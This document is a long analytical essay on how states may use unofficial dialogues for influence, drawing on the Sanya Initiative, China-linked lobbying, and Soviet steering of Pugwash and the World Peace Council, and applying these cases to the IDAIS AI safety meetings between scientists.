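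The officers wanted foreigners to believe something about China and repeat it at home, and many did. The officers don't seem to have asked them for favours.

### The Sanya Initiative

The Sanya Initiative brought together retired American and Chinese officers. They first met in February 2008, in Beijing and in Sanya, a city on the island of Hainan. Bill Owens, a retired admiral and former vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, came with three retired generals, Ronald Fogleman, Charles Wilhelm and John Keane. The leading Chinese participant was Xiong Guangkai, a former director of military intelligence. The Chinese host was the China Association for International Friendly Contact, nominally a civic organisation.

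Most of what outsiders know about the Chinese side's aims comes from a late draft of the 2011 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission cut the section on Sanya before publication, but the Washington Free Beacon obtained it and reported on it in *Chinese Communists Influence U.S. Policy Through Ex-Military Officials*. An American official told the Free Beacon that some participants and senior commissioners had worried about portraying the exchange negatively. The commission's chairman, William Reinsch, said he had supported the cut but did not say why. Because the section was cut, it is not a finding of the commission. The Washington Times (2012) nevertheless described it as a commission report when Republican officials took up a resolution calling for congressional hearings on the Initiative.

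According to the draft, the association is a front for the department of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that carries out propaganda and psychological operations against other armed forces. The draft also reports that the Chinese officers asked the Americans "to use their influence to press for a delay" in publishing the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military power, which Beijing often calls exaggerated. Fogleman then proposed a delay to American officials, without success.

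Owens confirmed part of this in written answers. He said the Chinese had raised the Pentagon report at the first meeting, but that he had never lobbied Congress or the administration to change it. His denial is consistent with the draft, which says a different man asked for a delay. The Free Beacon could not reach Fogleman. The Chinese side therefore almost certainly brought up the report and probably asked for help with it, though the wording of the request depends on a draft that the commission chose not to publish.

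The suspicion about arms sales has much less support. Owens wrote a newspaper article calling for a review of the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 law that is the basis for American arms sales to Taiwan. Joseph Prueher, another retired admiral who took part in Sanya, headed an academic commission that also favoured reviewing the sales. Beijing wants the sales to end, and the draft notes that the Americans' proposals "closely parallel themes" from their meetings. But the Free Beacon's account includes no request about arms sales, and the admirals could have concluded on their own that selling weapons to Taiwan makes a war more likely.

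There is also no evidence that the Chinese asked for favourable press coverage. The Americans wrote in their report on the first meeting that all four had begun to discuss writing articles as a "counterpoint" to current writing about China's military, such as the work of the journalist Bill Gertz. Gertz's newspaper reported the plan within weeks (The Washington Times (2008)).

Owens had business interests in China, and Larry Wortzel, a member of the commission, said that Americans on the association's trips often received offers of business there. That gave participants a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, but it doesn't show that anyone paid for an opinion. The American government knew about the meetings. Owens said he had consulted the embassy closely, and the Stimson Center, the Washington think tank that now runs the dialogue, says senior embassy staff have taken part.

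Stimson took over the dialogue from the EastWest Institute, another American think tank, and held its first meeting in November 2023. It renamed the dialogue and announced a "new leadership, funding base, participants and goals", according to the Stimson Center's *The US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2024). The Chinese co-host is still the same association. The American organisers evidently think talking to Chinese generals is worth the risk, and it would be hard to find a Chinese military host with no connection to the PLA.

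### The China-United States Exchange Foundation

The China-United States Exchange Foundation, founded in Hong Kong in 2008, later helped fund Sanya. EastWest Institute's *U.S.-China Sanya Initiative Dialogue* (2021), the organisers' account of an October 2018 meeting, lists the foundation as a donor. That donation can't explain the request about the Pentagon report, which came years earlier.

The foundation's chairman, Tung Chee-hwa, was Hong Kong's first chief executive after the handover from Britain. He was also a vice-chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a united front body. The foundation says it is independent and is funded by private donations.

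The China-U.S. Exchange Foundation's contracts show more about its purpose. *The China-U.S. Exchange Foundation and United Front "Lobbying Laundering" in American Politics* (Dotson, 2020) examines the public filings of seven American firms the foundation hired.

| Firm | Period | Fees in the filings | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fontheim International | 2009–2019 | $150,000 in 2018 | Lobbying, exchanges and "US-China dialogue programs" |
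| BLJ Worldwide | From 2010 | $313,200 in the first half of 2020 | Publicity, trips to China, the website China-US Focus |
| Covington & Burling | 2012–2014 | $110,000 in 2014 | Lobbying Congress |
| Capitol Counsel | From 2014 | $10,000 a month, later $15,000 | Meetings in Congress, trips for former members |
| Podesta Group | 2015–2017 | $290,000 in 2017 | Lobbying Congress |
| Wilson Global Communications | From 2017 | $13,000 a month, later $15,000 | Outreach to officials and African American leaders |
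| BGR Government Affairs | From 2019 | $400,000 a year | Advice and contact with officials |

BLJ's contract included "defending and promoting China" in the media, which goes well beyond helping two peoples understand each other. Capitol Counsel promised to distribute the foundation's materials in Congress and to organise and take part in its activities for former members of Congress. One former member, Charles Boustany, went on a foundation-sponsored trip in April 2019. He now lobbies for Capitol Counsel, which had a contract with the foundation throughout that year. Guests on such trips might be travelling with someone who works for a firm that the sponsor pays.

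Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, the hired firm is the agent and its client is the "foreign principal". Senator Ted Cruz of Texas confused the two in January 2018, when he wrote of the foundation's own registration "as an agent of a foreign principal". Inside Higher Ed correctly described the foundation as the principal. The filings prove that the foundation paid for lobbying, but not that it acted on Beijing's orders. Disclosure could also be slow. The registration that Dotson cites for Capitol Counsel dates from November 2018, almost four years after the work began.

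Cruz was writing to the University of Texas at Austin, whose new China centre hoped to get funding from the foundation. The centre's director, David Firestein, had proposed the funding, according to The Daily Texan's *China Policy Center declines funding from group tied to Chinese Communist Party* (2018). Firestein had previously been a senior vice-president of the EastWest Institute. The centre had already held its first event with the foundation, and one professor complained in an email that the event was full of propaganda.

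The university's president, Greg Fenves, refused the money. The Texas Tribune reported that he told Cruz he feared conflicts of interest and limits on academic freedom. He had spent two months reading about the foundation and had talked to American intelligence officials. He also said that before Cruz wrote, he had already ruled out using the foundation's money to pay for the centre's programmes. Nobody reported that the foundation had asked the centre to say or omit anything. A director at Johns Hopkins University, whose programme had taken the foundation's money, said it came with "absolutely no conditions or limitations".

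Fenves may still have been right, because staff at a centre that depends on one donor can come to avoid certain subjects without being told to. His refusal is evidence of the risk he saw, but it is not a proven case of interference.

### Wang Huiyao and the Wilson Center

In May 2018 the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, invited Wang Huiyao to speak on a panel about Chinese influence operations. Wang runs the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank he co-founded in 2008 and that often holds dialogues with Western institutions. Senator Marco Rubio asked the Wilson Center to disclose Wang's affiliation with the United Front Work Department.

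Wang had extensive ties to the united front system. He was a counsellor to the State Council and a vice-chairman of the Western Returned Scholars Association. He had also been a director of the China Overseas Friendship Association, a name that a bureau of the United Front Work Department uses externally. A 2020 Australian policy brief, quoted by Fox News, also called him an adviser to the department.

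He didn't appear on the panel. Fox News says the Wilson Center dropped him, but by another account he never confirmed he was coming. He visited other American think tanks instead, including the conservative Heritage Foundation, and went to the Wilson Center the following year.

Rubio's request was reasonable, because people at a panel on Chinese influence would want to know that a speaker held posts in the system under discussion. But the dispute produced no evidence that Wang had asked anyone for a political favour or concealed an instruction.

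His think tank has given conflicting accounts of its origins. In 2015 it said that a committee of the Western Returned Scholars Association had helped to start it. In 2023 it said this was incorrect, and that staff had claimed the connection because private think tanks in China need one to survive. If that explanation is true, a Chinese organisation may exaggerate its official ties at home and play them down abroad, which makes it hard for foreigners to tell how much those ties matter.

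The centre has also annoyed people in China. In 2021 it held an event at which scholars criticised the country's foreign propaganda, and posts about the event began to disappear from the internet. Nationalists attacked Wang for supporting easier residency for foreigners. In April 2019 the centre invited Michael Pillsbury, an American known for his hawkish views on China, to a forum, but his visa did not arrive in time. The Tribune reported that he told Reuters this might be retaliation for American restrictions on Chinese academics. If he was right, the Chinese state kept a guest out of a dialogue against the wishes of its Chinese host.

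More recently, Wang's audiences have learned about some of his posts from the start. *Huiyao Wang*, his biography for the French economic conference Les Rencontres Économiques, lists his former role as counsellor and his posts at two bodies under the foreign ministry.

### Which warning signs matter?

The table compares the three cases with the scientists' meetings, IDAIS.

| Feature | China Reform Forum | Sanya Initiative | Center for China and Globalization | IDAIS |
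|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked Chinese participants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prominent foreign guests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some agreement with Beijing's positions | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, but weak |
| Chinese host a front for spies or the military | Good evidence | Yes, according to the draft | None shown | None shown |
| Request about a particular government decision | None known | Delay of the Pentagon report | None known | None known |

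State links, famous guests and some agreement with Beijing appear in all four columns, so none of them shows whether a meeting was honest or manipulated. Dinners, paid travel and talk of friendship are just as common.

The circumstances of the request at Sanya were more unusual. The Pentagon was about to publish a report on the Chinese military, where the Chinese participants had spent their careers. Their guests were retired commanders who could get a hearing from the officials responsible for the report, and the Chinese side could ask them in private, without putting anything in a joint text. One case can't establish a pattern, but these circumstances would make a request more useful in any dialogue.

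The China Reform Forum had a hidden intelligence link, but this did not lead to a similar request. Changing foreigners' beliefs was apparently enough, so an organiser who watched only for requests would have missed this attempt at influence.

Holding a united front post was a poor indicator of involvement in these influence efforts. Wang had the clearest ties to the united front system, but the evidence against him was the weakest. The ministry behind the forum and the army behind Sanya are both outside that system. Screening guests only for united front posts would have excluded Wang but admitted the undercover officers.

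### How far do these cases apply to scientists?

Computer scientists are less able than retired generals to do a state a quick favour, since few of them can call an official and ask for a delay. Some do advise governments, though, and a Chinese participant could make a request similar to the Sanya one, such as asking an American professor to persuade the Commerce Department to postpone a new rule on chips. Such a request would not appear in a joint statement. The absence of Beijing's demands from the IDAIS texts is therefore good evidence about the drafting, but not about what participants asked each other privately.

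The draft on Sanya said that American intelligence had identified the department behind the Chinese host as a "major collector" of intelligence. Working scientists, whose knowledge is up to date, may be more attractive sources of information than retired generals, who know less about current plans every year.

The forum's method would work on scientists too, because they also want to know what Beijing is thinking. Ku recommends that Americans keep meeting Chinese counterparts but apply an "MSS discount" (for Ministry of State Security) to what they hear. At a scientists' dialogue, the discount should depend on whether the claim can be checked. If a Tsinghua researcher says that a test can catch a model deceiving its users, a colleague in Montreal can run the test. But the colleague can't check a claim that China's leaders would accept a limit on powerful AI, and the researcher may not know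 whether it is true.

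## What did the Soviet Union gain from Pugwash and the peace movement?

The Soviet Union courted foreign scientists for four decades, and historians have since read some of the instructions it gave its own scientists. Nobody outside China has comparable documents on the AI dialogues, so the Soviet case is the best available evidence of what a state can gain from unofficial meetings between scientists.

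Moscow worked through two very different organisations, the World Peace Council and the Pugwash conferences. It controlled the Council, which campaigned around the world against American policy. Western scientists started Pugwash in 1957, and Moscow did not control it, but did choose and brief the Soviet scientists who attended. American critics at the time often made little distinction between the two.

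### The World Peace Council

The council grew out of an international congress in 1949 and took its name at a second congress in November 1950. Its first president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist and Nobel laureate in chemistry. Even a sympathetic account, the Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal*, notes that the council rejected pacifism and the non-aligned peace movement, whose members criticised both sides' weapons.

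Its best-known campaign was the Stockholm Appeal of March 1950. Signatories demanded a ban on nuclear weapons under strict international control and declared that the first government to use them would be guilty of a war crime. About 500 million people signed, according to an encyclopaedia cited by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance in *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*. Many of them lived in communist countries, where refusing was risky.

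Much of the Appeal was unobjectionable, but it suited Moscow very well. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only in August 1949 and was far behind the United States, so a ban would have weakened the Americans more. The Appeal also condemned the first use of atomic weapons, but not starting a war with conventional forces. This applied mainly to the Americans, because Western governments relied on American bombs to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

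The council could also serve Soviet trade policy. In 1951 Moscow used it to propose an international economic conference, which brought 470 delegates from 48 countries to Moscow in April 1952. The historian Geoffrey Roberts writes in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), a collection of archival studies, that the conference's political aim was to weaken the Western embargo on trade with the communist bloc. This is the closest Soviet parallel to the fear that Beijing will use AI safety meetings to weaken export controls.

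The Soviet party's International Department directed the World Peace Council through the Soviet Peace Committee, according to an online encyclopaedia article on doc.surf. The committee kept funding the council until 1991, according to a similar article on Knowledge (XXG). Both sources are weak, but specialists also say Moscow was in charge. Matthew Evangelista, an American political scientist who has studied Soviet archives, calls the council "Moscow-directed".

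The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 tested the council's independence. According to Knowledge (XXG), only one delegate in the council's secretariat supported the invasion that September, yet the Soviet Union soon reasserted control. If the council had set its own policy, it probably wouldn't have dropped an objection that nearly all its officials shared.

Soviet officials used the term "active measures" for covert and semi-covert operations to influence foreign opinion and policy. Romerstein's *The World Peace Council and Soviet "Active Measures"* rightly applies the term to the council, but the term does not fit everyone who marched against nuclear weapons. Lawrence Wittner's three-volume history of the disarmament movement, the standard work, distinguishes the communist-led campaigns from the non-aligned ones, which had their own leaders and also criticised Soviet bombs.

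Moscow's control of the council made it less useful, and scientists whom Moscow did not control were more persuasive. Because Moscow had made "peace" its slogan, many Westerners came to distrust the word, and the leaders of Pugwash used it warily. By the mid-1980s even the Soviet Peace Committee thought the council had lost its influence.

### Instructions for Pugwash

Pugwash began with a manifesto against nuclear war that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955. Joliot-Curie signed it after proposing changes, so Pugwash overlapped somewhat with the council from the start. But Russell wanted a different kind of meeting. In October 1956 he told Aleksandr Topchiev, a leading member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, that participants should meet as scientists, pass resolutions unanimously and avoid "disputed political questions". The organisers of AI dialogues now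 use much the same method.

Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist who favoured friendship with Moscow, paid for the meeting. The Soviet Communist Party's leadership approved the country's four-man delegation.

The historian Fabian Lüscher, a contributor to Kraft and Sachse, found the delegations' instructions in the Academy's archives. The instructions for the second conference filled twelve pages and covered almost everything that might come up.

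| Conference | What Moscow told its delegates to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lac Beauport, Canada, spring 1958 | Rally scientists for a ban on nuclear weapons and tests, use the Sputnik satellite to show the danger of war, deny that peaceful nuclear plants are dangerous | The American physicist Leo Szilard suggested private Soviet-American talks, and Topchiev took the idea to Khrushchev |
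| Kitzbühel and Vienna, September 1958 | Get the conference to condemn American and British intervention in the Middle East, advertise Soviet science | The scientists issued the Vienna Declaration on the dangers of nuclear war, which condemned neither government |
| Baden, Austria, summer 1959 | Demand an end to all tests, dismiss Western objections about inspection | Americans and Russians accused each other over the stalled test-ban talks |

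This was steering by the definition used for the AI dialogues. A state set out to make the texts serve its position and recorded its method for doing so.

Soviet steering of Pugwash worked only in part. Topchiev reported that the Soviet view had prevailed in the Vienna Declaration, but he had to show the Party that the trips were worthwhile. Soviet delegates' reports are therefore poor evidence of success, but more reliable when they describe resistance from other participants. After the 1960 conference in Moscow, the published statement described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", but the delegation reported privately that the Americans had argued with it from the beginning.

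The Pugwash scientists agreed with Moscow that nuclear testing should stop, but this is weak evidence that the instructions had much effect. Many of the scientists already feared fallout, and a halt to testing was an obvious first step for anyone who wanted to slow the arms race. Moscow itself did not hold to the position. Ten days after the Vienna press conference, Khrushchev abandoned the pause in Soviet tests that he had announced in March.

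Publicity was the more dependable gain. In the summer of 1957 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko pointed out that scientists' "authoritative opinion" had a great influence on the public, and the Party's Central Committee ordered a press campaign about the conference. By mid-August 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement that praised Pugwash and supported the latest Soviet proposal on testing. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where a Nobel laureate declared that the government's position on nuclear weapons was the same as their own. Moscow used the reputation of the scientists who had met in Canada to make its foreign policy look like a scientific conclusion, though they had agreed to none of this.

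### The man from the KGB

Vladimir Pavlichenko, the fourth member of the first Soviet delegation, was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but he was also watching the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service. Lüscher, who bases this on earlier work by Wittner and the German scholar Bernd Kubbig, calls him an informant, while other writers call him an agent. How long he stayed involved matters more than his exact rank. He co-wrote three Soviet books about Pugwash in the 1960s. In September 1986, while in Geneva for arms talks, he visited the Pugwash office there, according to a letter from Pugwash (1986) to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. He wanted it known that he and a colleague had arranged Meselson's trip to Moscow "using separate channels".

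The suspicion that Soviet delegations included intelligence officers was correct in at least Pavlichenko's case. But there is no evidence that he wrote any Pugwash statement. His known work was reporting, making arrangements and watching the Soviet scientists he accompanied, who had more reason to fear him than the Americans did.

### The Senate's charge

In 1961 the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a 139-page staff analysis, *Pugwash conferences*. Thomas Dodd, the senator behind it, denounced the conferences as "communist conclaves". The analysis portrayed Soviet scientists as captives of "an inflexible political dogma" and their Western colleagues as unable to compete with them. The same subcommittee had accused the chemist Linus Pauling, who attended several Pugwash meetings, of "consistent pro-Soviet bias", as The Press reported in *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961). The subcommittee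 later published *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964).

Dodd was largely right about the instructions, though he could not have seen them. The historian Paul Rubinson, also in Kraft and Sachse, notes that Dodd's sources were only friendly articles in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. Praise from communists does not prove communist control. But Dodd was wrong about the Americans. The Soviet delegation's complaints from Moscow in 1960 would make no sense if the Western scientists had simply done what it wanted.

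A 1964 meeting in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, offers better support for Dodd's case. According to a press release from the meeting, one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, a senior American diplomat, called the conference "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". The physicist Alvin Weinberg warned American colleagues that the Russians at one conference had "relentlessly and skillfully" pressed for their own wording.

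But the Russians were not alone in disliking the plan. Bentley Glass, an American geneticist, thought the State Department had overestimated how much support the force had at home. Kraft (2020), in *Confronting the German Problem*, links the sharper criticism of the Western alliance to the growing weight of Europeans within Pugwash. West Europeans had their own worries about nuclear weapons in Germany, so the Soviet delegates probably needed to do little persuading. They then had a text to take home. In 1967, Foy Kohler of the State Department reported that Americans saw one such statement as a piece of "bacon" for the Soviet side.

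The charge did harm whether or not it was fair. President Lyndon Johnson said that Dodd could ruin him by calling him weak towards the communists, and in 1964 Johnson stopped sending the conferences the greeting that presidents had sent before. In Rubinson's account, American Pugwash scientists lost some of their access to government partly because of such suspicions. Their influence had peaked with the test-ban treaty of 1963.

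### Western governments tried as well

In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked Washington who would represent the United States at the next Pugwash conference, in Dubrovnik, and whether the Americans planned to plant official views there. The Americans said they were "very relaxed", but hoped the scientists would discuss harmless subjects such as helping poor countries. The Foreign Office had also given Pugwash two sums of £500 in 1962 through the physicist John Cockcroft, according to the Zuckerman Archive's *Pugwash, 5/3/68* (1968).

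The State Department briefed American participants discreetly but sent no official representative, so it could disown an awkward result. It also considered cutting off funds. These methods had some effect. Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who led the American group, admitted that at the Venice conference of 1965 he took "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than usual because he felt Washington was testing Pugwash.

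Donors also tried to influence the American group. In 1960 representatives of the Ford Foundation told it to replace its leaders with more "reliable" people if it wanted a grant. The group kept its leaders and still got the money. After the press revealed in 1967 that the CIA had secretly funded many American organisations, Feld checked his group's accounts and joked that the agency must have found Pugwash too unreliable or too ineffectual to support.

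Moscow also helped fund Pugwash. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Academy gave the London office $3,000 in Western currency and a credit of 5,000 roubles that the office could hardly spend. In 1968 Mikhail Millionshchikov, by then head of the Soviet group, offered to match in sterling whatever British donors raised, according to the Zuckerman Archive's *Pugwash, 1/4/68* (1968). The offer made Pugwash somewhat dependent on Moscow, but equally dependent on British donors.

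Both sides therefore tried to guide Pugwash, but Soviet scientists had less freedom to refuse. Feld adjusted his tone to keep his access to the State Department, but his colleagues could turn down its requests and keep their jobs. A Soviet scientist who ignored the Party's directives would have been left out of the next delegation.

### Andrei Sakharov

Moscow also benefited from Pugwash's inaction. Andrei Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became the country's best-known dissident. In August 1973, forty members of the Soviet Academy denounced him in *Pravda*. Two of them, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn and Aleksandr Vinogradov, had represented the Soviet Union at early Pugwash conferences.

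In January 1980 the Soviet government banished Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. The US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint meetings with the Soviet Academy in protest. Pugwash kept meeting Soviet delegates without making Sakharov's release a condition.

Moscow would not have needed to ask for this silence about Sakharov. An organisation that exists to bring two sides together can hardly exclude one of them, and Pugwash's leaders had always tried to keep other disputes out of its meetings. As a result, colleagues of Sakharov who had attacked him in print could still present themselves as independent scientists. The silence can reasonably be defended, because the contacts Pugwash had built proved useful later in the decade, but it was not neutral, since it suited only one of the two governments.

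### Arguing against missile defence

Soviet scientists went abroad with instructions, but they also brought ideas home. In 1959 Topchiev forwarded to the Central Committee a paper in which Szilard argued for a stable balance of nuclear threats. Topchiev disliked the paper and advised the Party not to publish it, but the leaders still learned of its argument. Pugwash (1964) claimed in its newsletter that its discussions had also inspired Gromyko's 1962 proposal to let both sides keep a small number of missiles during disarmament, though this is Pugwash's own assessment of its influence.

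The best-documented case concerns anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that both countries should do without them. This sounds perverse, since the weapons protect people. The argument had two parts:

1. If one country can shoot down 100 warheads, its rival will build at least 100 more to be sure of getting through. The defence speeds up the arms race.
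2. Defences work best against a weakened enemy. In a crisis, a country that strikes first destroys many of its rival's missiles on the ground and needs to stop only the few that come back. If both sides have defences, both have a reason to shoot first.

The second point was particularly strange to a Soviet audience. Soviet planners still meant to strike first if they believed an American attack was coming, so they did not see an incentive to strike first as a defect.

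Millionshchikov was deeply sceptical at Udaipur, but he met Americans informally over the following months and was more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who knew him before and after attributed the change to those conversations. Much of the persuading took place outside the main conferences, some of it in a small Soviet-American study group that grew out of a suggestion Szilard made at Lac Beauport.

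Soviet leaders took longer to accept the case for limiting missile defences. Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin rejected it when the Americans made it at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. At a Pugwash conference the same year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits while a Soviet military official argued against them. Political leaders in Moscow noticed the dispute, and in December Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group. Formal negotiations began in 1969. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. They lowered the limit to one in 1974.

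Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that the scientists helped change Soviet policy. Rani, a researcher who examined each step of his argument for readers interested in funding such dialogues, largely agrees but finds some steps much weaker than others.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Americans persuaded Soviet scientists | Strong, especially for Millionshchikov | Some Soviet scientists reached the same view by reading American articles |
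| Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders | Weak. They had access, but hardly any record survives of what they said | American officials put the same argument to Soviet leaders directly |
| The leaders agreed to limits for this reason | Weak | They may have wanted any arms agreement and doubted that the defences would work |

She thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' argument was crucial and that the leaders would have signed without it. That seems fair. Evangelista interviewed many of the people involved, and people who have spent years in such meetings tend to remember them as important. But the surviving files are incomplete, and people often advised Soviet leaders in person.

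Sakharov is the best example of the rival explanation in the first row. He never took part in the early conferences, but he knew the American arguments from published articles. In 1967 he wrote to the Soviet leadership to support a joint halt to missile defences. Few Soviet scientists were so independent, and a conversation with an American they trusted probably influenced the others more than an article about American security.

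In September 1972 the Soviet Pugwash group drafted a memorandum to the Academy's leaders that credited Pugwash proposals with a part in six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. The group had an obvious interest in claiming this, but it is still striking that Soviet scientists justified Pugwash at home by its contribution to agreements, when in 1957 the Party had valued it mainly for propaganda.

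The reporting system that Moscow built to control its delegates may even have helped an American argument reach the Kremlin. Evangelista suggests that Pavlichenko could have reported on the missile discussions directly to the top leadership, in which case the argument arrived through the KGB.

The treaty did less than its admirers hoped. Both countries already had doubts about the defences, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. Rani thinks the treaty mainly helped by easing relations and simplifying later negotiations. She also points out that American scientists already had the idea and used the Pugwash meetings to spread it. The case is therefore better evidence of persuasion than of joint invention.

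### Evgeny Velikhov's committee

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, partly based in space. Two months later Soviet scientists formed a committee to oppose it. Their chairman, Evgeny Velikhov, is a clear example of a state-linked participant. He was a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy who also advised the Central Committee on advanced weapons.

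The committee was useful propaganda because its members could attack the American programme in public but could not discuss secret Soviet work on similar weapons. They also had a case to make at home against copying the programme. Around 1980 Velikhov had taken part in a review of a Soviet proposal for interceptors in orbit, which the reviewers rejected as too expensive and too easy to attack. The same objections applied to Reagan's plan. The committee's members could use their discussions with American critics of the programme both to attack it in public and to argue against a Soviet version.

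Velikhov's contacts also gave American scientists access to the area around a Soviet nuclear test site. For decades the United States had said it could not trust a ban on underground nuclear tests without monitors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet government had resisted because it regarded such monitors as spies. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy agreed to let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, place seismometers near the test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American scientists were recording there by July.

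Both sides gained from the Americans' work in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted to embarrass Washington for not doing the same, so photographs of Americans working there were excellent publicity. The Americans got a precedent for inspection, along with measurements of how shock waves travel through the local rock, which help to detect and measure explosions. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to turn off their instruments during the explosions.

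Moscow liked the publicity, but that alone would be an odd reason to call the project manipulation. The instruments worked regardless of anyone's motives, and a propaganda gesture that gives the other side real data is much more useful to that side than one that gives it only a declaration.

By then Sakharov was back in Moscow. At an international forum there in February 1987, he urged the government to stop insisting that missile cuts depend on limits to Reagan's programme. Two weeks later Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, separated medium-range missiles in Europe from the dispute. Gorbachev had other reasons to want an agreement, and nobody can say how much Sakharov's speech influenced him. But some of the most useful advice at the forum came from a scientist who opposed the official position and for whom Pugwash had not campaigned.

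### Did the KGB promote nuclear winter?

In the early 1980s scientists warned that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and cause crops to fail across much of the world, an effect they called nuclear winter. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, later said that the KGB had used false Soviet findings to spread the theory in the West and build opposition to new American missiles in Europe. The journalist Pete Earley published Tretyakov's account in *Comrade J* (2008).

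Tretyakov's claim could mean that the KGB publicised the theory or that it invented it. Publicising it would have been ordinary Soviet practice, since the theory made American missiles look more dangerous. His word is not enough to prove a particular operation, but the general claim is plausible.

The stronger claim fits the scientific record poorly. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen and the American chemist John Birks published the first major paper on smoke and darkness after a nuclear war in a Swedish journal in 1982. A group that included the American astronomer Carl Sagan modelled the cooling in 1983. Both groups published their methods, so other scientists could repeat the calculations with different assumptions. Some later models produced milder cooling and others severe cooling. Researchers still argue about how much smoke would rise and how long it would stay in the atmosphere, and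 a KGB campaign could not settle either question.

Soviet scientists did work on nuclear winter, notably at the Academy's Computer Centre under Nikita Moiseev. The historian Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, whose work Evangelista discusses in Kraft and Sachse, argues that contact with American modellers had its deepest effects inside the Soviet Union, where it made global computer modelling respectable. Moiseev used the results to develop ideas about governing the planet that did not rely on Marxism-Leninism or central Party control. The KGB may have promoted nuclear winter to frighten Westerners, but the theory also changed minds in the Soviet Union.

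### Where the parallel with China fails

The Soviet record supports some of the suspicions about AI dialogues, because the state wrote instructions for scientists, sent a KGB man with them and exploited the results in its press. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) nevertheless treats Pugwash as a political actor in its own right, and the missile defence exchanges support that view. But there are several reasons to be careful about applying any of this to Beijing.

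The first Pugwash scientists and the Soviet government both wanted an end to nuclear testing, so Moscow could promote its own policy by publicizing what the scientists said. Beijing has no equivalent policy on AI. The scientists in the IDAIS meetings ask for compulsory limits on the most powerful systems, and when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese state media attacked him. A Chinese official who wanted to repeat Gromyko's 1957 press campaign would have to leave out much of what the IDAIS scientists signed.

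Pugwash was also almost the only place where Soviet and American scientists could discuss security in the late 1950s. Chinese and American AI researchers, by contrast, read the same papers, build on the same published models and often trained in the same laboratories. Any one dialogue is therefore less valuable to Beijing as a source of contacts and less necessary as a way to change Chinese minds. A Chinese scientist in Millionshchikov's position may be persuaded without a meeting like the one at Udaipur.

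AI also differs from missiles in who controls it and how easily it can be monitored. Governments owned all the missiles, and satellites could count launchers and large radars. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and photographs can't show outsiders what a model can do. A Soviet scientist who persuaded Brezhnev had persuaded the only buyer of missile defences, while a Chinese scientist would have to persuade the government to restrain companies it is counting on for economic growth.

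Beijing also has no equivalent of the World Peace Council for AI. The World AI Cooperation Organization is openly a body of governments and does not present itself as a citizens' movement. China's history with Pugwash suggests a departure from the Soviet model as well, since China withdrew its scientists after 1960 and did not send them back until 1985.

The biggest difference between Pugwash and the AI safety dialogues may be only that the Soviet archives opened. In 1961, Senator Dodd's staff suspected that Moscow was instructing its delegates but had to rely on newspaper articles, while the twelve pages of instructions for Lac Beauport stayed in the Academy's files. No such document has emerged about an AI safety dialogue, but none had emerged about Pugwash by then either.

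## How free are Chinese participants, and do the dialogues also influence Beijing?

Nobody has published instructions to a Chinese scientist who attended an AI safety dialogue, but the general rules for such trips are easier to find. They help explain why a professor might go quiet when the discussion turns to surveillance, and they show that Beijing worries about what its scientists might reveal or pick up abroad.

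### Permission to attend

Chinese universities typically have a president for academic affairs and a Party secretary for political leadership, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese university leadership changing but party ties still key* (2026). Under Party rules issued in 2021, the Party committee decides "all major issues", according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Ruling Party Takes More Direct Control of Colleges, Universities*. In December 2023 Tsinghua, whose institutes often take part in AI safety dialogues, announced that it was merging its president's office with its Party committee's office, according to Times Higher Education's *Party strengthens control of Chinese university administration* (2024).

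Chinese academics need approval for most dealings with foreigners. Zhang (2022) describes the process in *Chinese governance of International Academic Exchanges*. A professor who wants to go abroad applies to the university's international office, or sometimes to the government. Education ministry rules from 2015 capped groups at six people and limited a work trip to five days in one country, which leaves little time for anything besides a four-day meeting like the one in Venice.

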